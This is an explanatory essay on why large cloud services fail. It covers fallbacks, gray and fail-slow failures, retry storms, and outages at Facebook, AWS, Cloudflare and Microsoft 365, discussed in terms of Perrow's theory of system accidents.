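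Redundancy's effect on coupling is less clear. In the earlier fraud check example, sharing the load spread the failure. Spare machines loosen coupling only if they have room for the extra work, which AWS's additional 50% provides. A finance department looking for savings would probably cut that capacity first, since on most days it does nothing visible, and this is another example of the drift Rasmussen described.

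Perrow mostly treated tight coupling as a given, because physics imposes much of it in a nuclear or chemical plant. The heat in a reactor core has to be removed, for example. A web service, by contrast, handles millions of separate requests, and refusing one usually doesn't harm the others. Engineers can also change how two programs depend on each other by editing the code. So designers of these services can loosen tight coupling, one of the two conditions that are supposed to make accidents inevitable.

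The techniques that keep services running while parts of them are broken loosen coupling but add complexity, the other condition Perrow blamed for accidents. Cook, much like Perrow, warned that the remedies people adopt after accidents usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. I think this warning applies to some techniques more than others.

A local copy of the routing information only removes a dependency, while a rule that starts new work when something fails, such as querying a different database, creates a new connection.

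### The case against fallbacks

A fallback is a backup method that a service uses only when its usual method fails. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that fallbacks can cause more problems than they fix, and that a bad one may do no damage for years. In 2001, the servers for Amazon's shopping site kept frequently used data in a cache, a fast local store, and queried the main database if the cache failed. When the cache did fail, the database could not handle the extra queries. A fault that should have affected only part of the website took all of it down and disrupted order fulfilment as well.

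The precaution ran so rarely that nobody had seen it under real conditions, and it sent a flood of work to a part of the system that had been healthy. AWS now tells customers not to let programs bypass a failed cache this way.

Defenders of designing for failure reply that the systems a service relies on during a failure are tested constantly if they also handle everyday work. In AWS's three-zone design, all the zones serve customers every day. When one fails, the other two continue the same work at a higher volume. AWS also tests each zone at that higher load in advance, because a load that hasn't been tested can be as dangerous as untested code.

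Keeping backup paths in constant use is a good way to test them, but it isn't always possible. A database that allows only one machine to accept changes must switch to a standby when that machine fails. Load shedding does nothing until there is an overload, so Netflix creates overloads on purpose to test it. An AI provider that switches to a weaker model when its main one is overloaded also needs a way to test the switch.

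Rarely used fallbacks sometimes work. In the remaining STELLA incident, a company's system for building and testing software failed, and the engineers needed that same system to install the repair. They used a fallback set aside for this purpose, and it worked. One success doesn't prove much, but these engineers chose when to use the fallback and could watch what it did, whereas Amazon's servers had switched automatically.

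### A shop page without recommendations

Suppose that each product page in an online shop includes a box of recommendations, which comes from a separate service. One of the shop's web servers receives 500 page requests a second and can work on 200 at a time. A page normally takes 0.1 seconds, half of it spent waiting for the recommendations. The number of requests in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes:

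$$500 \times 0.1 = 50$$

The server is therefore using a quarter of its capacity. Then the recommendation service stops answering.

If the server waits two seconds before giving up, each page takes 2.05 seconds. To keep up, the server would have to handle 1,025 requests at once, but it can handle only 200, so it completes about 98 pages a second. Roughly four in five visitors get nothing, even though the products, prices and checkout all work. The table compares this result with the results of two simple changes.

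| Design | Time per page | Requests in progress at 500 a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait up to 2 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1,025 needed, 200 possible | About 80% of visitors get no page |
| Wait up to 0.2 seconds, then leave the box out | 0.25 seconds | 125 | Every visitor gets a slightly slower page without recommendations |
| Circuit breaker open, box left out | 0.05 seconds | 25 | Every visitor gets a fast page without recommendations |

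On normal days, a shorter wait means some recommendations that would have arrived a little late never appear. The circuit breaker avoids almost all of the wait but needs sensible settings.

The shop's managers may dislike the empty space and ask for a list of bestsellers instead. Computing that list from the orders database whenever recommendations fail would repeat Amazon's mistake, because each server would send up to 500 new queries a second to the database that the checkout needs. A safer design is to save a bestseller list on every server each night and show it on every page, adding personal recommendations when they arrive in time. The list may be a day old, but the code that shows it runs constantly and adds no load to other systems when the recommendation service fails.

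The shop still loses the sales the recommendations would have brought in, and its engineers may not notice. Every page loads, so an indicator that counts successful page loads stays at 100%. Unless the engineers also count the pages served without recommendations, the recommendations could stay broken for weeks.

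## Why do monitors miss some failures, and why do some outages outlast their cause?

The shop in the last example could lose its recommendations for weeks because its engineers checked only whether pages loaded. Cloud companies have the same problem with their own systems. Most techniques for surviving a fault begin with a program that detects it, and engineers usually design these programs as if a part either works or has stopped. But a part can also slow down, lose some of its messages or compute wrong answers. And an overload can continue long after engineers fix whatever started it.

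### Gray failure

A gray failure is a fault that harms the users of a component while the component's health checks find nothing wrong. The name refers to the colour, not to the Gray who studied Tandem's computers. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) give this definition in *Gray Failure*, a study of incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They compare what an application experiences with what the system's own monitoring reports.

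| | Monitoring reports no problem | Monitoring reports a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Application works | Normal operation, or a fault that does no harm yet | Repair can begin before anyone suffers |
| Application suffers | Gray failure, so no repair begins | Ordinary failure, so repair begins |

A fault can move through several of these boxes. For example, a program that never releases the memory it has used runs well at first. It then becomes slow for its users while its health checks still pass, and a repair starts only when it crashes.

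In one Azure case, each virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) sent a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it was running. When a fault such as a driver bug cut a virtual machine off from the network, the heartbeat still got through because it travelled through the physical machine underneath, so Azure did nothing until the customer complained. The monitoring record of one such machine showed it as unhealthy only when the customer rebooted it.

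Redundancy can make a gray failure worse. Azure's data centres have several core switches, which pass messages between groups of servers. If one switch stops, the network sends traffic through the others, but if it silently drops some messages, the network keeps using it. Now suppose that a single request sends messages to $m$ servers and waits for almost all of them to reply. If each message goes through one of $n$ switches at random, the chance that the request uses a particular switch is

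$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$$

If a request sends 100 messages, each through one of 16 switches chosen at random, the chance that it uses any given switch is 99.8%. Suppose each switch has a 1% chance of being faulty at any moment, and any request that uses a faulty switch is late. At least one switch is faulty about 4% of the time with four switches and about 15% of the time with sixteen, so requests are late nearly four times as often with sixteen.

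This is close to the worst case. If a faulty switch drops only 1% of its messages and losing one makes a request late, about 0.9% of requests are late with four switches and 1.0% with sixteen. The share barely rises because each switch carries less of the traffic when there are more of them. Extra switches do serious harm only when a faulty one is likely to delay any request that touches it.

Automatic repair can also spread a gray failure. One Azure storage server was badly short of capacity, but because of a reporting bug, the program that assigned data to servers kept sending it more. The server crashed, rebooted, received more data and crashed again. Eventually a failure detector took it out of service, which put more pressure on the remaining servers. They began to fail in the same way, and the outage spread widely. The shop's watchdog did much the same when it removed one slow machine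 after another.

Huang and colleagues write that, in their experience, gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they give no count. The claim is likely true under their definition, since a fault that grows slowly will often affect some user before it sets off an alarm. In a talk also called *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still blamed it for major breakdowns at Azure.

Engineers can catch more of these failures by monitoring more than the heartbeat. Measuring network traffic inside the virtual machines would have revealed the driver bug much sooner. Engineers can also send test messages between servers to imitate what applications do, or combine reports from many machines. At Azure, the computing, storage and network teams sometimes blamed each other when virtual machines crashed after losing contact with their discs. Mapping the crashes onto the network layout often identified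 an overloaded storage system or a rebooted switch. But no provider can track everything its customers' programs do, and test messages add load to a system that may already be struggling.

### Hardware that slows down

Engineers call it a fail-slow fault when hardware keeps working but far below its normal speed. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto et al., 2018) collected 114 reports of such faults from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories. Engineers and operators who remembered the incidents wrote the reports, which cover 2000 to 2018. Their clusters ranged from 100 machines to more than 10,000. If an institution had seen the same cause many times, the study counted it once.

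Some reports gave more than one cause, so the total in the table is 125.

| Cause | Times reported | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or wear in the device | 45 | Worn flash memory needed up to four extra attempts to read |
| Firmware, the software built into a device | 21 | A batch of solid-state drives stopped responding for seconds at a time |
| Surroundings | 20 | Somebody had pinched an optical fibre |
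| Temperature | 12 | A clogged air filter overheated a switch, which then lost 10% of its messages |
| Configuration | 10 | Start-up software set processors to run too slowly |
| Power | 8 | A motherboard supplied too little power under heavy load |
| Unknown | 9 | Engineers simply replaced the part |

Of the 125 causes, 50 (40%) lie outside the device, in its surroundings, temperature, configuration or power. (The paper's summary gives 32%, which doesn't match its table.) In these cases, replacing the slow part may not help, and testing it elsewhere may not reveal the fault. One vendor spent months at sea level trying to reproduce a fault that occurred only at high altitude.

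Finding the fault took engineers minutes in 1% of cases, hours in 10%, days in 11%, weeks in 18% and months in 23%. The time was unknown for the other 37%. So about two-thirds of the cases with a known time took weeks or months. This figure is fragile, because the numbers in an earlier version of the study by Gunawi and colleagues, with 101 reports, give about half. The engineers also remembered these incidents because they were severe, so a typical slow part may not take as long to find. And the study can't show how often hardware slows down, because it didn't count healthy machines.

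One slow part can slow down many healthy ones. In one report, a network card slowed from a billion bits a second to a thousand, and a cluster of 100 machines slowed down with it. Gunawi and colleagues explain how this happens in Hadoop, a system that divides large calculations among many machines. When a task runs more slowly than the rest, Hadoop starts a second copy of it on another machine. But if every task needs data from the machine with the bad card, they are all equally slow, so Hadoop doesn't start copies. The tasks keep occupying slots on healthy machines until new jobs can't start. In an experiment on 30 machines, one bad card cut the cluster's output from 170 jobs an hour to one job an hour within four hours.

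Automatic error correction can hide the early stages of a fail-slow fault. Memory repairs small errors, drives reread damaged data, and networks resend lost messages. Each correction takes a little time, which hardly matters while errors are rare. As the part wears out, it may spend much of its time on corrections, but engineers can see only a slow machine. Gunawi and colleagues want devices to report frequent corrections instead of hiding them. The software above the hardware also needs work. Dong, Hua and colleagues were still studying it seven years after the Gunawi paper, in *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (2025).

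### Processors that compute wrong answers

A slow part shows up in response times, but a processor can also return a wrong result at normal speed and without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Google and Meta each published a paper on such processors in 2021, and Gunawi and colleagues list wrong results among rare hardware errors.

The usual protections are better at catching errors in moving data than errors in calculating with it. A checksum is a short number calculated from a message. The receiver calculates it again, and if the two numbers differ, the message has changed on the way. In one of the fail-slow reports, a router's faulty memory was altering messages. The checksums didn't match, so the servers sent the messages again, and the fault slowed the network instead of corrupting the data. But if a processor adds up a customer's bill incorrectly and then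 sends the total, it calculates the checksum from the wrong total, and the receiver finds no mismatch. Storing three copies of the data doesn't help, because all three contain the same error.

To catch a processor's wrong answer, engineers have to repeat the calculation on another processor or check the answer in some other way. If two results disagree, engineers know that one is wrong, but not which one. With three results, they can outvote a single bad processor, but this takes three times the computation. More general methods can tolerate any kind of misbehaviour as long as it affects fewer than a third of the machines. Huang and colleagues knew of no production system that used these methods in 2017, apparently because they were too expensive and complicated. Ordinary availability targets don't catch the error because they count a wrong answer that arrives on time as a success.

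### Overloads that sustain themselves

A metastable failure continues after the event that triggered it has ended. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that Bronson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and that Lexiang Huang and colleagues assembled a larger set of industrial incidents in 2022. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at AWS, write in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that such failures are rare but are a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages, including several at AWS.

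Before the failure, the system is in a vulnerable state, meaning it works normally but could not recover by itself from a large enough disturbance. The trigger is a disturbance of that size, such as a burst of traffic or the loss of some servers. A sustaining loop then keeps the system overloaded. The best-known loop is a retry storm, in which slow answers cause retries that slow the answers further.

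Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and its users make 700. If an app gets no answer within one second, it tries again, up to three attempts in all. Then a fault stops the servers from answering for five seconds. By the third second, the apps are sending 2,100 attempts a second, of which 700 are new requests and 1,400 are retries of requests from the previous two seconds. When the fault ends, 8,400 attempts are waiting.

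The servers work through them in order of arrival at 1,000 a second. A new attempt therefore waits more than eight seconds, but the app that sent it gives up after one. The servers are healthy and fully occupied, yet they spend all their time on requests that nobody is waiting for. Every attempt still fails, so the load stays at 2,100 and the queue keeps growing. To recover without any other change, the service needs the load to fall below its capacity while every request is still using all three attempts:

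$$3 \times \text{demand} < 1{,}000, \quad \text{so demand} < 333$$

Operators who limit traffic would have to turn away more than half of their users for a while, even though the service could easily handle all 700 requests on a normal day.

The example assumes that new requests keep arriving at the same rate, that the queue has no limit, and that the servers do the full work for every attempt, including those the apps have abandoned. Real users may give up, which reduces the load, or reload the page, which adds to it. After a one-second stall, only about 700 attempts are waiting, and the servers can clear them in time. After a two-second stall, 2,100 are waiting, which is enough to start the storm.

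### Stopping a retry storm

In this simple model, a service that allows $k$ attempts per request is vulnerable to a retry storm whenever demand exceeds $1/k$ of its capacity. With three attempts, the threshold is about 33%. The three-zone design that AWS recommends has 50% more capacity than the work needs, so it runs at about 67%. The spare capacity is enough to survive the loss of a zone, but not a storm in which every request arrives three times. Running the service at under a third of its capacity would prevent the storm, but few companies would pay for that many idle machines when changing the retry policy is much cheaper.

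A retry budget limits retries to a share of new requests. The table shows what happens in the example under different limits.

| Rule | Load if every attempt fails | Demand must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 700 | 1,000 |
| Two attempts | 1,400 | 500 |
| Three attempts | 2,100 | 333 |
| Retries limited to 10% of new requests | 770 | 909 |

With the 10% limit, at most 3,850 attempts are waiting after the five-second fault. The servers then shorten the queue by 230 attempts a second, and after about 12 seconds it is short enough for new requests to succeed. During small faults, the limit also causes some requests to fail that would have succeeded with another retry.

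Backoff makes each app wait longer before every new attempt, which gives the servers time to clear the queue before the retries arrive. It doesn't reduce the number of attempts in the long run if demand stays at 700 and every request still uses three attempts. If all the apps waited exactly the same time, their retries would arrive together and could restart the storm, so engineers usually add a random delay.

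Load shedding limits the queue directly. Suppose the servers let at most half a second's work build up and refuse everything else. Of the 2,100 attempts arriving each second, 1,000 succeed. Fewer failures mean fewer retries, so the load falls to about 1,260 attempts per second, then to about 870, and from then on every attempt succeeds. This works only if refusing an attempt takes almost no computing capacity and the servers discard the old backlog.

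Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the real problem is the order in which the servers do their work, which shedding load doesn't address. They suggest putting new requests in one queue and retries in another, and serving the new ones first. In the example, once the servers had cleared the backlog, they could answer all 700 new requests a second and have capacity left for 300 retries. This avoids the delay of backoff, but each attempt must carry a label showing whether it is a retry.

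These measures work best if engineers install them in advance. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, incident reports repeatedly show that once a storm has begun, only drastic steps such as restarting the system or cutting off communication end it.

### What the models prove

Alvaro and colleagues model a server that can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Requests time out after nine seconds, and clients retry three times. In a simulation, traffic rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue is still full. If operators instead limit traffic to 8 requests a second after the burst, the server recovers quickly.

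By the rule in the worked example, a limit of 8 would be far too high. It is low enough in their mathematical model because the model lets at most 20 requests wait for another attempt. Three-quarters of these return over each nine-second timeout, so retries add at most

$$\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{20}{9} \approx 1.7$$

requests a second. That brings 8 to 9.7, just under capacity, and 9.5 to 11.2, which is over it. The model is vulnerable only when traffic is between about 9 and 10.5 requests a second, whereas the service in the worked example is vulnerable from a third of its capacity upwards. How much spare capacity a service needs therefore depends heavily on how its retries behave.

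The model is a Markov chain, which moves at random between states at rates that depend only on its current state. The state is the number of requests in the system and the number waiting to retry. Without retries, this is the standard queueing model, and it has no metastable behaviour. A long queue shrinks if traffic is below capacity and grows if it is above. With retries, the queue can stay either short or full for a long time.

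Alvaro and colleagues prove that the time it takes to leave such a condition is related to the eigenvalues of the matrix of rates, which are numbers that describe how quickly the chain's behaviour changes. One eigenvalue is always zero. If the next one, $\lambda_2$, is very close to zero, the expected time before the server leaves the condition is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{1}{|\lambda_2|}$$

They also prove that a full queue in the model will eventually empty by itself, but this can take a long time. In a two-server example inspired by an industrial service, they calculate a time scale of ten million seconds, or nearly four months.

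These proofs are about the model, not a running service. The model assumes random arrivals and working times that follow a particular distribution, and it replaces individual timeouts with averages. At first its results did not match those of a more detailed simulation, so Alvaro and colleagues adjusted it, in one case by changing the timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54. The simulation also only approximates the real system. The researchers report that models of three servers or fewer reproduced many problems at a large cloud company within hours instead of weeks, but give no count of the problems or of the false alarms.

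Farahbakhsh and colleagues make fewer assumptions about timing. They start with components that each return to normal on their own if the rest of the system behaves well, and measure how far each one is from normal, such as by a server's backlog of requests. A metastable fault is a cycle in which each component can take an action that keeps the next one away from normal. In a retry storm, the app's retries overload the server, and the server's useless answers to old attempts keep the app retrying.

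They prove that a metastable failure can't happen without such a cycle, but a system can contain the cycle and never fail, because it may do the helpful work before the harmful work, as the server with separate queues does. The proof assumes that the components can settle down together when conditions are good, and that actions taken at the same moment have the same effect as some sequence of single actions. It also needs a suitable measure for each component, and nobody has shown that one always exists.

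One outage at a large gaming company persisted without a retry storm. A cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active and replaced any that stopped sending heartbeats. After several servers crashed, the others became too busy to send theirs. The manager deactivated them and activated replacements, but deactivation was quick and activation was slow. By the time the replacements were ready, too few servers were active, so the replacements were overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling indefinitely, even after the crashed servers had recovered.

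Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that waits before putting a server to sleep. The wait has to be longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the heartbeat timeout, so if these are 60 and 10 seconds, it has to be more than 70. The design doesn't depend on knowing that busy servers miss heartbeats. They prove that this version recovers from any such set of crashes, provided messages arrive reliably and the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. But they offer only the proof, and report no trial of the manager on real servers.

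### Are these failures predictable?

Perrow considered some accidents inevitable because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. These results weaken his argument as it applies to metastable failures. A retry storm follows a sequence that engineers now know well, and they can estimate the danger with simple arithmetic. In Perrow's terms, a company that suffers a retry storm today has probably had a component failure accident. Engineers also don't need to predict the trigger, because a retry budget limits the storm whether it begins with a bad cable or a burst of traffic.

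The theorem about cycles goes further because it lets designers look for dangerous loops that have never caused an outage. A program can check the parts in pairs, and even the 499,500 pairs in a system of 1,000 parts might be manageable. But somebody first has to describe every part and everything it can affect.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident that shows how hard this is. An air conditioner failed, and a server overheated. A temperature-control program put the server to sleep to cool it. The load balancer, which distributes work among servers, treated the server as idle and sent it more work, so it stayed hot and the cycle repeated. A model of queues and retries would have missed this because heat connected the parts, much as oil and a shaft connected the tanker's cargo to its engine room. Farahbakhsh and colleagues accept that removing such faults beforehand is often impractical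 or even impossible.

Gray failures and slow hardware also make lasting overloads harder to predict, because the prediction depends on a service's actual capacity. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, receives 850, and limits retries to 10%. Its load can't exceed 935, so it should recover from a brief fault. If slow hardware has reduced its capacity to 900, the service still handles its normal load and passes its health checks. But retries after a brief fault can now push the load above capacity and start an overload that continues after the fault is over.

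## Were the largest cloud outages system accidents?

Cloud companies usually publish an account of a large outage, so readers can apply Perrow's distinction to real cases. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that the operators had not foreseen and cannot at first understand, and the harm spreads faster than they can act. All four outages below easily meet the second condition, so whether each was a system accident depends mostly on the first. The companies may lean towards describing an outage as a system accident, because they look better if the cause was a rare combination of events than if it was an ordinary mistake.

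### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook connects its data centres through a private network called the backbone. On 4 October 2021, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to measure the backbone's available capacity. The command instead disconnected all the data centres (Facebook, 2021). A program that audits such commands should have stopped it, but the program had a bug.

Another precaution then made Facebook disappear from the internet. DNS turns a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address, and networks use BGP to announce which addresses they can reach. Facebook ran its DNS servers at smaller sites around the world, and each site withdrew its BGP announcements if it lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because users then go to another. This time every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their announcements.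 According to Communications of the ACM, the DNS servers were still working, but nobody could reach them.

The outage lasted nearly six hours and affected 3.5 billion users, according to Reuters figures repeated in *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026). techyes' *Facebook dns bgp outage backbone maintenance* (2021) reports that security measures around the equipment slowed the repair, and that engineers then brought services back gradually because a sudden restart might have caused more crashes.

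The smaller sites' withdrawal looks like a system accident, much like the one in the online shop, but it probably made little difference to users because those sites could not reach the data centres anyway. A bad command and a broken check caused the main damage. Facebook had built the check because it expected bad commands, so this part of the outage is closer to a component failure accident. This classification is tentative because Facebook has not said what the command was or what bug broke the check.

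Microsoft's cloud failed in a similar way in October 2025. According to *Azure outage* (Combs, 2025), a faulty configuration change got through because a software defect had disabled the mechanisms for blocking such changes.

### AWS, October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other AWS services use to store their own data. It runs on a large and changing set of machines, so AWS updates its DNS records automatically. One program, the Planner, writes lists of working addresses, called plans. Another program, the Enactor, applies the plans and runs as three copies, each in a different Availability Zone.

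Late on 19 October 2025, two of these copies got in each other's way in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began applying it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and then started deleting old ones.
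3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use.

DynamoDB's main address in the region now pointed to nothing. The deletion had also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. They found the problem in 50 minutes and had restored all the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

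Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about 80% of it came after the original repair. EC2, the virtual-server service, has a management program that regularly checks each physical server and holds a lease, a temporary record that the server is under its control. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring all night. When DynamoDB came back, the program began renewing them all, but this took so long that the renewals timed out and rejoined the queue. The overload sustained itself, and AWS had no established procedure for ending it. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the management machines, which restored the leases by 5:28 a.m.

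New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The load balancers began using some of these servers before the settings arrived, so health checks failed on parts that were working. The checks alternated between passing and failing, and automatic failover took healthy capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers turned off the failover.

This is the clearest system accident of the four. The extra Enactors, the clean-up and the health checks were all meant to make the service more reliable, and each did roughly what its designers intended. The original fault was an ordinary race condition, a bug that depends on which of two programs acts first, and checking the plan again before writing it would have prevented the outage. But that fault doesn't explain why AWS needed most of the next day to recover after repairing it.

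Some of the precautions worked. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, as static stability is meant to ensure. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass an account-data system that stopped responding. But that system kept responding with invalid answers, a gray failure the site's designers hadn't planned for, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

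### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its programs scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file of traits to look for. Because attackers change their methods quickly, Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions created duplicate entries that doubled the size of this file. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the software reading the file had a size limit and failed when the file exceeded it. Sites that relied on Cloudflare began showing error pages.

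The network kept failing and recovering because the engineers were updating the database gradually, and the file was bad only when the query ran on an updated part. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also happened to go down. These symptoms confused the engineers, some of whom thought they were under attack. Most traffic was flowing again after 3 hours and 10 minutes, once they had put back an old copy of the file. Full recovery took until 17:06, nearly six hours after the outage began.

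This case is harder to classify. Nobody expected a database permission to stop web traffic, and that is the kind of hidden connection Perrow described. But one change led to a large file that stopped the software, and no second failure had to coincide with the first. It seems closer to a component failure accident that engineers had trouble recognizing. Updating the database gradually was a sensible precaution, but it made the accident harder to recognize. The file itself reached every machine without a canary release.

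On Cloudflare's older software, the same file caused every visitor to receive a score of zero, and sites that blocked likely bots turned away large numbers of real people. These customers saw no error pages, so a count of server errors would not have shown the problem.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft runs two separate sets of gateway servers for incoming connections to its office services. Most of these services can switch between the two sets, but Exchange Online, the email service, can use only one.

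In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway that Exchange uses. The fix contained a defect in how it handled locks, which make programs take turns using something they share. Under certain loads, the programs spent so long waiting for each other that the server ran out of processor time and memory and stopped responding. Microsoft had released the fix gradually over several weeks, and it had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder.

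North American traffic then reached its daily peak while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting and chat service, had also moved its traffic onto the gateway. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says these conditions together were "within normal operating parameters" and would have done no harm without the defect.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
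| 12 November, 01:07 | A routing problem in the eastern US causes Teams to switch automatically to the Exchange gateway |
| 16:20 | The outage begins |
| Before 18:20 | The failure has spread through the gateway |
| 19:20 | Engineers determine that the problem is missing servers, not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | The main disruption ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
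| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The times of the diagnosis, partial reversal and final declaration come from El Cronista (2026), and the times of the disruption come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*.

When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to the others. If the total traffic stays the same, losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each remaining one by about 16%, and losing 80% makes it five times as high:

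$$\frac{1}{1-0.14} \approx 1.16 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1-0.80} = 5$$

Each failure therefore made the next more likely. At the peak, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Earlier reports gave this figure as a share of all the gateway's servers. The traffic then moved to other regions. Barriers inside the gateway should have contained the failure but did not. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* attributes this to a separate issue, without giving details.

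Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as it came back. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers wrote a new update. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could move to the other gateway.

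The outage meets both parts of the test. Neither the defect, which had been harmless for months, nor that combination of conditions would have caused the failure without the other. The failure also spread through the gateway in under two hours, while engineers needed three to identify the type of problem.

But missing capacity, extra Teams traffic and the daily peak mostly had the same effect of giving each server more work. Engineers already know that software can fail under heavy load, and that a failure can spread when the surviving machines take over the work. Microsoft's engineers could have expected this kind of accident even if they couldn't have predicted this particular one.

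Microsoft also changed its account of the missing 14%. On 16 November, Charles Lamanna, the executive vice-president responsible, attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. Four days later, the final report attributed it to the routine installation of a new version. If the later account is correct, the missing 14% was not a failure, and the failures that combined were the July defect, the routing problem and the broken barriers.

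In an internal memo that Reuters saw, Lamanna reportedly said that the component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". IBTimes UK takes this as a remark about the component's history. It also fits an error-budget calculation, since an outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes would use up ten years' budget at an availability target of about 99.97%.

### Power and cooling failures

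Several outages in 2026 began with problems in buildings rather than software. On 19 October, a power disruption hit one of Google's London zones. Batteries kept the equipment running for a while, but a faulty controller prevented the emergency generators from taking over, according to Financial Express's (2026) summary of Google's report. The outage lasted about six hours. It is a good example of a component failure accident, because Google had installed batteries and generators in case the mains failed and would have had little trouble understanding why the zone lost power.

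Part of one AWS zone in Northern Virginia went down on 7 May when it overheated and lost power. Servers shut down automatically as the temperature passed safe limits, and most of the recovery took 21 and a half hours. This also looks like a component failure, but the public description is brief and comes from an outage tracker run by Control Plane, not from AWS. It could be missing an odd interaction like the one that followed the failed air conditioner in the earlier example.

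An Azure outage later that month is harder to classify. Lightning disturbed the voltage to cooling systems in the western US, and rising temperatures forced shutdowns in two zones. Each step follows from the one before, but zones protect customers only if they fail separately, and these two did not.

The AWS power failure lasted longer than the AWS system accident of the previous October, so system accidents don't necessarily take longer to repair. The failures differed more in how far they spread. Those caused by heat or power loss stayed within one or two zones, while the software failures reached a whole region or the whole world because the machines there shared the same records, file or defect.

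### Would simple tests have prevented them?

The best evidence against calling such outages inevitable is a study of ordinary bugs, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014). It examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. These five widely used systems store or process data across many machines, and all were designed to tolerate the failure of individual parts. The study separately analyzed catastrophic failures, in which most or all users lost service or data.

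In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it badly. In more than half, simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the mistake. On this evidence, many large failures that look like system accidents result from careless programming in code that rarely runs.

Cloudflare's outage fits this well. The software detected that the file was too large and failed, when it could have kept using the previous file. A test with an oversized file would have revealed the problem. Facebook could perhaps have found the bug in its audit program by testing it with a command that disconnected everything. The AWS race condition would have been harder to find because it depended on the timing of several programs, and the EC2 overload appeared only when a huge number of leases expired together. Microsoft ran load tests, but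 on the wrong machines.

The usual reply is that this is hindsight. Cook warned in his essay on complex systems that people who know how an accident ended tend to think those involved should have seen it coming. Anyone who has read Cloudflare's report can name the test that would have caught the bug, but before the outage it was one of countless tests the engineers might have run. The warning from Davis-Besse was likewise one report among thousands.

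Yuan and colleagues' own results support part of this reply. The failures usually required an unusual sequence of several events, according to a summary of the study with the same title, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2021). Nobody could have tested every such sequence.

But engineers don't need to know the sequence to test what the program does at the end of it. They can find each place where the code handles an error and cause that error on purpose. The list is long but finite, so they can test every item without guessing which will matter. Hindsight is therefore a weak defence for Cloudflare, though a much better one for AWS. The objection is also limited because the study sampled faults in individual software systems, which are weaker evidence of what happens when a database, a server manager and a load balancer all recover at the same time.

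### What providers could restore and customers could not

Microsoft delivered almost all of the delayed email. Its servers normally retry a message for 24 hours, only ten minutes longer than the main disruption lasted, and Microsoft extended the limit to 48 hours while it cleared the backlog. Microsoft found that no business messages were permanently lost, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) is therefore not quite right in reporting that no email was lost.

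The outage caused harm that delivering the delayed email later could not undo. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that it affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors' practices and community services in Britain's National Health Service. Some operations were cancelled, staff went back to paper records, and urgent referrals were disrupted, including some for cancer. Some British police forces could not receive crime reports online. Law enforcement agencies had trouble processing bail payments, which may have kept some people in custody for extra hours. The vehicle maker Workhorse postponed its results call by four days.

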